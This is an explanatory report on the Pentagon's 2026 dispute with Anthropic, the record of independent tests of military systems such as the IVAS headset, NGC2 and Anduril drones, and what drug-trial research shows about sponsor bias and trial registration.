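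On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to accept and said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were somewhat contradictory, since the first treated the company as dangerous and the second treated it as indispensable.

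Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure Congress created mainly to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls it the first such designation of an American company.

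### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws with similar purposes. Anthropic (2026) challenged them in separate courts, which is how the company could win one case and lose the other.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked Hegseth's order and one designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington DC | Refused to suspend the other designation |
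| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington DC | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

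By contrast, the majority of the Washington judges held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Two weeks earlier, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had described the move to other suppliers as nearly complete.

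The two courts disagree partly about what testing can catch. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. It later stopped relying on this argument, since nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The remaining fear was that Anthropic would supply a sabotaged new version. Lin pointed out that cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and that the government had not explained in its file why those tests would miss the sabotage.

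The government's case against Anthropic in particular rested on trust, since it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at the appeal hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The Pentagon could have argued that no practical set of tests covers everything a large model might do, so testing might miss a rare fault. But that is equally true of models from OpenAI or Google.

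Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, gave one stronger reason for distrust. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. No commander could accept that in the middle of a battle. But Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March and wrote to Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal, which suggests he did not really expect sabotage.

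On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned pro-government rulings by its own panels in three major cases since 2018.

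### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said the military would put their tools to "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but the companies have not published enough of their contracts to confirm this.

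As written, OpenAI's red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions are at least as broad as the two restrictions Anthropic kept. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's contract as largely "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Legal experts have also questioned whether the red lines have much effect unless the contract specifically excludes those uses.

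To illustrate their doubt, suppose the military wants to buy location data from phone apps and have a model search it for patterns in Americans' movements. If the law forbids this, OpenAI's red line against mass surveillance adds little. If the law allows it, that red line conflicts with the permission for all lawful uses, and the outcome depends on which clause takes priority and who decides what "mass surveillance" means.

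### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth held that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a military that had to respect different prohibitions for each supplier would be hard to command. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, makes the argument in terms of planning. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor supplying essential AI while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

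Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. His principle was that a company may decline to supply a product for a use it cannot perform safely. Engineers routinely set similar limits when they state the maximum load of a bridge or crane, and few people would call that a veto over the owner. Anthropic also had less to gain from its position than sellers usually do when they influence a rule. It told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, though a reputation for caution may appeal to other customers.

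The two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The case would be harder if only one company's model were good enough, because its refusal would then limit what an elected government can do. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

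The penalty against Anthropic raises a concern for testing. A maker usually knows its product's weaknesses before the buyer does, and the Pentagon's own guidance relies on developers to disclose them. A company that has seen Anthropic lose its defence business may be more reluctant to tell the Pentagon that its model is not ready for a task.

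## Do companies' claims hold up when someone else tests the system?

Anthropic warned the Pentagon that its model could not yet control weapons reliably. Companies more often advertise what their products can do, and independent testers occasionally check those claims. Few such checks of military AI are public, and most were unfavourable. Much of the evidence comes from official test reports and audits, and the rest from a leaked memo and press investigations.

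### The Army's headset

In 2018 Microsoft won a $480 million Army contract to turn its HoloLens headset into a combat goggle, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which projects maps, a compass and thermal images into a soldier's view. A 2021 production agreement was worth up to $21.88 billion for more than 120,000 headsets. In Microsoft's *U.S. Army to use HoloLens technology in high-tech headsets for soldiers*, programme director David Marra predicted a "profound impact on soldier safety" and a marked drop in friendly fire.

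Microsoft had collected almost 80,000 hours of feedback from soldiers by February 2021. In one of the company's own trials, soldiers crawling along the ground broke the dials off their control packs. Alex Kipman, who created HoloLens, admitted that with those dials "we would have passed the spec" and delivered something that failed many soldiers.

But soldiers can spend thousands of hours giving feedback on a product and still dislike it. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army surveyed soldiers on whether they accepted the headset but never set a minimum level of acceptance. The Army replied that its regulations already covered this, but the inspector general answered that nobody had clearly specified a threshold for this headset.

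The Army held the most informative trial in June 2022 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, under a plan that the operational test office (DOT&E) had approved. Infantry soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with their existing equipment. They also fired with both on three ranges, by day and by night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the infantry company did better on its missions with the old equipment. On the range where soldiers moved in pairs, those wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache or eyestrain. Microsoft had predicted less friendly fire, but soldiers complained that they could not tell friend from foe.

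Three missions are a small sample, and the soldiers were probably more used to their old equipment, but the mission results, the shooting results and the complaints all counted against the headset. The test office also found that, according to soldiers and their leaders, the headset "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements" (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2022).

An earlier version had met its reliability requirement that March, in a test that the Army's programme manager ran. Reliability was worse in June, but the hardware had changed in between, so the difference does not prove the manager's test was easier.

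Microsoft and the Army were consistently optimistic. After a trial in 2019, the Army told Janes that it had dealt with most of the faults or would do so before fielding. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft's Military Goggles 'Alive and Well' Despite Delays* reports the test office's view that the system had not yet proved able to serve as a "fighting goggle". It also quotes Marra, who said that work with soldiers was ensuring that the headset "exceeds the Army's objectives".

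The Army tested later versions less:

| Version | Operational test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 2022 | In storage |
| 1.1 | None | In storage |
| 1.2 | Planned for April 2025, then cancelled | About 400 units used to help design a successor |

GAO's annual weapons assessment, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), reports that the Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions and will field none of them. It puts the programme's cost at $1.8 billion.

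GAO found that version 1.2 did not adequately fix the earlier versions' weight or poor performance in dim light. In Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, an Army spokesperson said that the low-light sensor and reliability had improved enough, but that the headset was too expensive to produce in quantity. The cancelled test could have helped to settle the disagreement. In fiscal 2024 only the programme office tested version 1.2 with soldiers, and DOT&E watched parts of one event.

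Most of the complaints were about the headset's optics, comfort and reliability, not AI. The case is good evidence that a seller can stay confident in a product after poor test results, but it provides little evidence about how well military AI recognises objects.

Anduril took over the contract in April 2025. According to GAO, the company itself will run continuing assessments of version 1.2 with Army brigades, in place of the operational test the Army cancelled. GAO considers this good practice for improving a design. The results are weaker evidence for deciding whether to buy, because Anduril is competing with Rivet and Elbit Systems of America to build the successor, called Soldier Borne Mission Command.

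Anduril says its version of the goggles will give troops "superhero-like abilities" and draws on 260,000 hours of soldier input, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). Those hours come from the programme whose headsets are now in storage. Anduril may well have learned from them what to avoid, but they are not evidence that it succeeded.

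Army Rangers tried Anduril's first prototypes in summer 2026 at the company's own test site in Seattle. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had cut some functions from 21 button clicks to two. The Army had not yet cleared the Rangers' own comments for publication. Anduril also volunteered that the prototype's night-vision arrangement was not the right solution, and won approval to redesign it. Testing of the new design should start in early 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it performs as advertised.

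### A fast prototype with weak security

In July 2025 Anduril won a contract to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield network for the Army. Palantir and other companies also worked on it. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril boasted that the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks later. On 30 September Anduril published an account of an exercise in Colorado in which soldiers fired 26 live artillery missions.

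By then Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, had written a much harsher assessment. In an internal memo of 5 September, quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, he found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". He wrote that the Army lacked the visibility and controls to secure the platform, and that people seemed to be rushing to add features without real oversight. According to a Reuters story in The Sunday Guardian, Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting access undetected.

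Chiulli's findings do not contradict Anduril's account of the exercise, because Anduril publicised speed and function while Chiulli examined security. Gunners may be able to fire promptly over a network even if an enemy could also enter it. A company can therefore mislead a buyer with accurate results by choosing which qualities to report.

Anduril called the assessment "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in "the Palantir platform", but Chiulli was judging NGC2 as a whole, including other companies' applications that ran on it. Anduril had a reasonable case for showing soldiers an unfinished product. Zach Kramer, who heads its mission command office, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company was not waiting to create a perfect system before rolling it out. Soldiers can point out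 faults such as a clumsy menu early, but they may never notice a security fault.

The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials said that security teams continuously scan new software and that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences during trials and passed its findings to the developers.

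These are sensible measures, but the officials described procedures more than results, and some of those officials are responsible for making NGC2 succeed. Army Cyber Command is less involved in the programme, so its assessments would be the best evidence that the faults are gone.

Meanwhile, after a year of exercises with two divisions, the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" in *Army leaders*, an article on its website. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reports awards worth $93.6 million for new applications. Each application will need checking, and outside applications were part of Chiulli's original concern.

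### Drones and drone boats

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident in *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), part of which Law in Action reposted in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Navy personnel wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added their own warnings, which was unusual in such a routine document. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

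Other makers have had similar trouble. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) reports that in Navy tests of boats from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, drone boats collided and a support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, according to Taiwan News. This is harder than what Ukraine did with its successful attack boats, so some failures are to be expected.

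Anduril's Altius drone has a longer and more disputed record. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, claimed in 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment, according to The Defense Post. But front-line soldiers of Ukraine's security service found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Britain's defence ministry said the Ukrainian navy had expressed satisfaction with the drones, DroneXL (2025) reports. Ukraine's armed forces refused to comment, citing state secrets.

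All of these statements could be true. Suppose 50 drones each destroyed a target worth $5 million, for a total of $250 million. The success rate would be 83 per cent if Ukraine had launched 60 drones, but only 5 per cent if it had launched 1,000. Luckey's figure measures the damage but not the number of launches, so it can't show whether the drone is reliable. The navy and the security service may also have used different models against different defences.

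In combat, the enemy rather than the seller decides how hard the test will be. Russian jamming exposed weaknesses in Ghost, Anduril's reconnaissance drone, and the company released a new version, Ghost X, to fix them. A Ghost X later crashed in a US Army exercise in Germany, which Anduril attributed to a rotor problem. But armies at war seldom keep the careful records that testers need. Ukraine has also made little use of Western drones. A Ukrainian minister said that 96 per cent of the million drones his country sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, according to Reuters.

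In November 2025 a US military aircraft dropped an Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could fly and carry out surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* attributes the details to an Air Force test summary. On the day of the crashes, the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract for testing, training and support of Altius drones, which shows that it still wanted the drone but is not evidence of how well it performs.

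Anduril called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It also described failures as a natural and intentional part of testing. That argument is sound for a prototype, because engineers who never see a failure have probably not looked for the limits. It is less persuasive for a drone that the company was already advertising as a success in combat, though dropping it from an aircraft may have been harder than an ordinary launch. A buyer would need to know how many comparable flights there were to judge whether two crashes are isolated.

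### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

Military leaders say Maven has greatly reduced the time it takes to identify and strike targets. Toh and Ayoub acknowledge these statements but warn that many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested.

Speed can hide a problem with accuracy. Suppose analysts propose ten targets a day and get one wrong. If software lets them propose 100 a day with the same error rate, they will make ten mistakes a day and have less time to catch each one. Officials who hear only that the work goes ten times faster would not learn this. They would need an accuracy figure for a particular object, in stated weather, with a stated version of the software. Accuracy figures would also have to cover phone locations, social media and radar, which Maven now uses as well as video.

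The most serious question about Maven's reliability concerns a February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children at the start of the US-Israeli war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven had helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

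Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike.

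The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot check Palantir's denial, which may be correct, or tell whether software proposed the school as a target, passed on an old database entry or had no part in the choice.

If outdated intelligence was the cause, the software could have passed every image-recognition test and still have contributed to the deaths. A program that retrieves an old description of a building will label a school as whatever stood there before. To catch such errors, testers would have to examine the whole process, from the age of the data to the time officers have to question a recommendation.

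### Claims that held up

Good results are harder to find and usually come from the office that runs the programme. GAO's annual assessment includes several for conventional weapons. Lockheed Martin's Precision Strike Missile failed during the first phase of its operational test, but officials say they have since overcome the problems. The programme office told GAO that the missile proved accurate and effective in Operation Epic Fury. Raytheon's StormBreaker bomb reached initial service on a Navy fighter after more than five years of delays, and the Navy has used it successfully in combat.

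These cases support Anduril's point that a weapon can fail tests and later work. They are weaker evidence that sellers' claims were right, since GAO was repeating what officials said. Neither case is much evidence about AI. The better results for AI products are partial. The headset helped soldiers navigate, and NGC2 passed fire missions to the guns.

### What a fair comparison would need

A handful of cases can show that some claims failed, but not how often claims fail. Reporters have more reason to write about a drone that crashes than one that lands, while companies publicise their successes. Secrecy hides evidence of both successes and failures. DOT&E put the headset's detailed results in a separate report and its findings on the headset's vulnerability to hacking and jamming in a classified annex.

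GAO's assessment comes closest to a like-for-like comparison in its account of a new short-range missile to replace the Stinger. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which are competing to build it, reported how mature their critical technologies were. The Army then assessed the same technologies and found some less mature than the companies had reported. Officials could not say for certain why, but suggested that the companies may have interpreted the definitions of maturity less strictly, which can make ratings too optimistic even when no data is invented. This is only one programme, and the comparison is between judgements about technology, not test scores.

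No one appears to have compared seller-designed tests with independent ones across many military systems, as researchers have done for medicines. Researchers would have to choose the systems before anyone knew the results, publish all the results, and run both tests on the same version of each system. Otherwise, a company could blame a poor score on old software, as Anduril did with NGC2.

The researchers would also need to tell a biased test from one that is merely easier. As with the two sets of footage for the vehicle finder, they could put a rival's product through both tests and measure how many more points the seller's product loses. One pair of products could show an extra drop by chance, so they would need many pairs. If the extra drop averaged 10 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between systems, they would need about 32 systems for an 80 per cent chance of detecting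 it by the usual statistical standard ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 31.4).

Comparing old test records would be cheaper, and the Pentagon should already hold many of them. But the military usually tests a product later than the company does, after engineers have had time to fix faults. The product might therefore do better in the military's test even if the company's test was too generous, which would make the company look more honest than it was. The military's tests also tend to be more realistic, which would lower the scores. To separate these effects, researchers would have to rerun at least some of the tests on the same version of the product.

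## What do drug trials show about tests run or paid for by the maker?

Researchers have compared drug trials run or paid for by the maker with other trials since the mid-1990s, but no such comparison exists for military systems. Companies, universities and governments often test the same drug on similar patients, and most published reports identify the funder. Researchers have published hundreds of studies of the industry's influence, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

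In a typical trial, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparator, either an established drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), so that the company cannot give its drug to the healthier patients. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking what, which keeps the doctors' hopes for the drug from influencing their assessments. Military testers can seldom blind a test this way because, for example, soldiers can tell which headset they are wearing.

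### Sponsored drugs get better results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, pools 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in sponsored studies.

| What the papers compared | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
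|---|---|---|---|
| Results favouring the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favouring the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

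Cochrane also checked for common flaws in how trials were run, such as faulty randomisation or losing track of patients. Sponsored studies were no worse on these, and they were better at blinding. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias which standard quality checks do not explain. This is possible because the checks cover whether researchers carried out a trial properly, and a company can randomise and blind a trial perfectly while giving patients too little of the rival drug. A military checklist that covers only procedure would have the same gap.

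Part of the difference could be innocent, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in, while universities investigate the doubtful ones. Trials that directly compare two companies' drugs are a better test for bias, because the two drugs can't each be better than the other on the same measure.

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports they found. For 30 of the sponsored trials, they replaced the drugs' names in the abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", hid the doses, and asked two doctors which drug came out ahead. The doctors agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 trials they chose the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite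 conclusions depending on which company had paid.

The doctors judged abstracts, which can be more favourable than the full data. Two companies can also both truthfully report that their own drug did better, if one measures symptoms and the other measures weight gain. But a reader who saw only one company's trials could not have known from them that the other company's trials found the opposite.

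*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates the sponsor's influence from the drug's quality more cleanly, by comparing trials of the same two drugs, or of the same drug and a placebo, under different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, paid for alone, but in only one of three with other funding.

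Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its own maker was involved. The maker's involvement raised a drug's chance of being the best in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39 per cent. Oostrom found that the innocent explanation is partly true, since companies do test better drugs than other funders. But they also choose weaker comparators, and a large gap remains when her method holds both factors constant. The result comes mostly from antidepressant trials. There were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect alone, so her study doesn't independently confirm the pattern Heres and colleagues found.

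Other recent studies have had mixed results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023) found that company involvement in heart trials made almost no difference to the size of the reported benefit (a ratio of 1.01). But companies had funded 88 per cent of those trials, which left few others for comparison. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* (2023) examined studies that combine many trials to rank several treatments. In matched comparisons, every company-sponsored study reached a favourable conclusion, against 80 per cent of the others, though the measured benefits did not differ importantly.

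*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (2023) reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the 303 trials funded only by companies and 80 per cent of the 106 with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general. Together, these studies link company money more consistently to favourable conclusions than to larger measured effects.

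### The trials that disappeared

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) draws on records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that include trials companies had not published. To get approval to sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, specify beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data, and later hand over the results and raw data. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for the same trials.

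| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles made it appear that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded (48 of 51), whereas the FDA found that 51 per cent had (38 of 74).

The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. To compare trials that used different scales, Turner and colleagues took the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on placebo, and divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. This effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The journals exaggerated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by between 11 and 69 per cent. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the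 complete data, so a product with biased evidence isn't necessarily useless.

The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the unfavourable results or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors got a distorted picture of the evidence, though each published trial may have been well run. A commander who knows a product only from its maker's announcements is in much the same position.

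### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

A product can do well in a test because it was compared with a weak alternative. A new drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the drug doctors already prescribe. Similarly, a seller of the vehicle-finding software could test it against analysts with outdated equipment, or against last year's version of a rival product.

A trial can favour the sponsor's drug by giving the competing drug at the wrong dose. By the mid-1990s, research suggested that the best daily dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 milligrams, and that higher doses caused more side effects without working better. In one design, the maker's trials used 2 to 6 milligrams, while several of its competitors' trials allowed up to 12. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams a day, below its most effective dose of 20. Heres and colleagues identified these as possible sources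 of bias.

In image-recognition software, the alarm threshold is the equivalent of a dose. Testers could set it so that a rival's product raises too many false alarms or misses too many vehicles. With a language model, they can write prompts that work well with one product and badly with another. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to propose the dose for its own drug, since it knows the drug best. Military testers could likewise let each seller configure its own product, within limits that apply to everyone.

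The length of a trial can also affect its result. Doctors have to raise the dose of some drugs slowly, so a short trial may end soon after patients reach the full dose. A one-day test of software could similarly penalise a product that takes a week to learn but works better afterwards.

Sponsors can also influence which patients take part. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials compared it with some newer drugs, and reports seldom made clear whether the trials had excluded patients who had already failed to respond to it. Including such patients would make risperidone look worse. A seller of military AI could bias a test against a rival in the same way, by filling it with footage on which the rival's software had failed before.

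Some trials aim only to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, so their conclusions depend heavily on how large a gap they allow. Heres and colleagues objected to trials that treated a drug as equivalent even if it might deliver only a little over 60 per cent of the older drug's benefit. By that standard, if analysts found 90 of 100 hidden vehicles, software that found 55 could count as their equal.

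Researchers can change a drug trial's verdict even after it has finished by changing the endpoint, the outcome by which they judge the drug. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck. If they can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the chance that they will have a success to report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

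Turner and colleagues found what looks like endpoint switching in the 11 articles that presented unsuccessful trials as positive. Each highlighted a favourable result, although the drug had failed on the outcome specified beforehand. Nine left out the original outcome altogether. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (2018), which covers the same trials and 31 more, identifies five articles that reported a failure in the text but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. If a military AI system's accuracy is disappointing in a test, the company can switch endpoints by advertising how quickly the software proposes targets.

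A sponsor can leave failures unpublished or report a success several times. Heres and colleagues noticed conference posters that described the same trial but listed different first authors, so readers could mistake them for separate studies. One successful drone exercise can likewise appear in a company announcement, an army article and a conference talk. Buyers need to know how many separate exercises there were, including those nobody announced.

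It is hard to say which of these mechanisms matters most. Heres and colleagues stressed dose and trial design but acknowledged that they had no proof that these changed any result. They thought most of the problems were too subtle to be deliberate. Oostrom tested whether trial design explained the gap by comparing the length, dosage and size of trials and the age, sex and initial illness of the patients. For the same pair of drugs, these hardly differed between funders and did not explain the gap. When she added unpublished trials, most of the gap disappeared. Sponsors may still have made design choices that her data did not record, but missing results seem to have been the larger problem, at least for antidepressants.

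Test design could matter more in defence than in medicine. Drug researchers use a few standard scales and mostly similar designs, which limits what a sponsor can adjust. The designers of a military AI test have far more choices, as the snow images showed.

### What registration changed

Researchers register a trial by entering its design and main outcome on a public list, ideally before they enrol a patient. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, opened in 2000. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 law extended compulsory registration and required the results of many trials to be posted.

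*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, the treatment showed a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers might once have presented as the main result.

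Companies still contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and 21 of those 23 failed to show a benefit. This is some evidence that tests can be honest when the seller helps to pay. But a public institute led these trials, so they are weaker evidence about trials that a company runs by itself.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change. They ruled out a switch to tougher comparators, because about 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo. Other possible explanations are that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add, and that the institute was directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials.

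The outcomes measured also changed. In a simple sorting of the trials the paper lists, 16 of the earlier ones judged the treatment by intermediate measures, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. Such measures are often easier to improve than survival. But without those trials, the successes still fall from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

The dates are a more serious problem for the registration theory. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before the registry opened, so most had probably started before anyone could register them. Registration may have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have committed them to a plan before they started.

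Antidepressants provide a second comparison, this time of trials that companies ran to win approval. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer drugs:

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive trials, according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Unsuccessful trials reported openly | 11% | 47% |
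| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The trials succeeded about as often as before, but journal articles overstated the benefit by half as much, 0.05 instead of 0.10. The researchers found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. They think the new rules probably played a major part, but say lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting anyway. Oostrom also found that sponsorship had a smaller effect after the journals' rule began, and among registered trials.

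Enforcement has been weak. By 2022 the US government had forgone more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results, and many journals were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials of newer antidepressants, six remained unpublished and two more appeared only in a combined article that presented them as a success.

Registration also doesn't stop a sponsor from openly planning an unfair comparison. A company can register a trial that gives patients too little of a rival drug, then follow the plan exactly. In the 2023 study of the most cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of trials with a published protocol and 84 per cent of trials without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

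Journals ask who made such plans to help readers judge them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends that researchers describe the funder's part in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its examples is a statement that the drug company Merck had a role in everything from the study's design to the writing. An equivalent statement for military AI would name who chose the footage, configured each product and scored the results.

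### Rules that companies and regulators write together

Drug companies also help to write the general rules for trials. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Until then, companies often had to repeat tests because each region had different requirements. Experts from the regulators and the industry draft each guideline together. The regulators then publish the draft for public comment, and only they adopt the final text. Each regulator applies it in its own jurisdiction.

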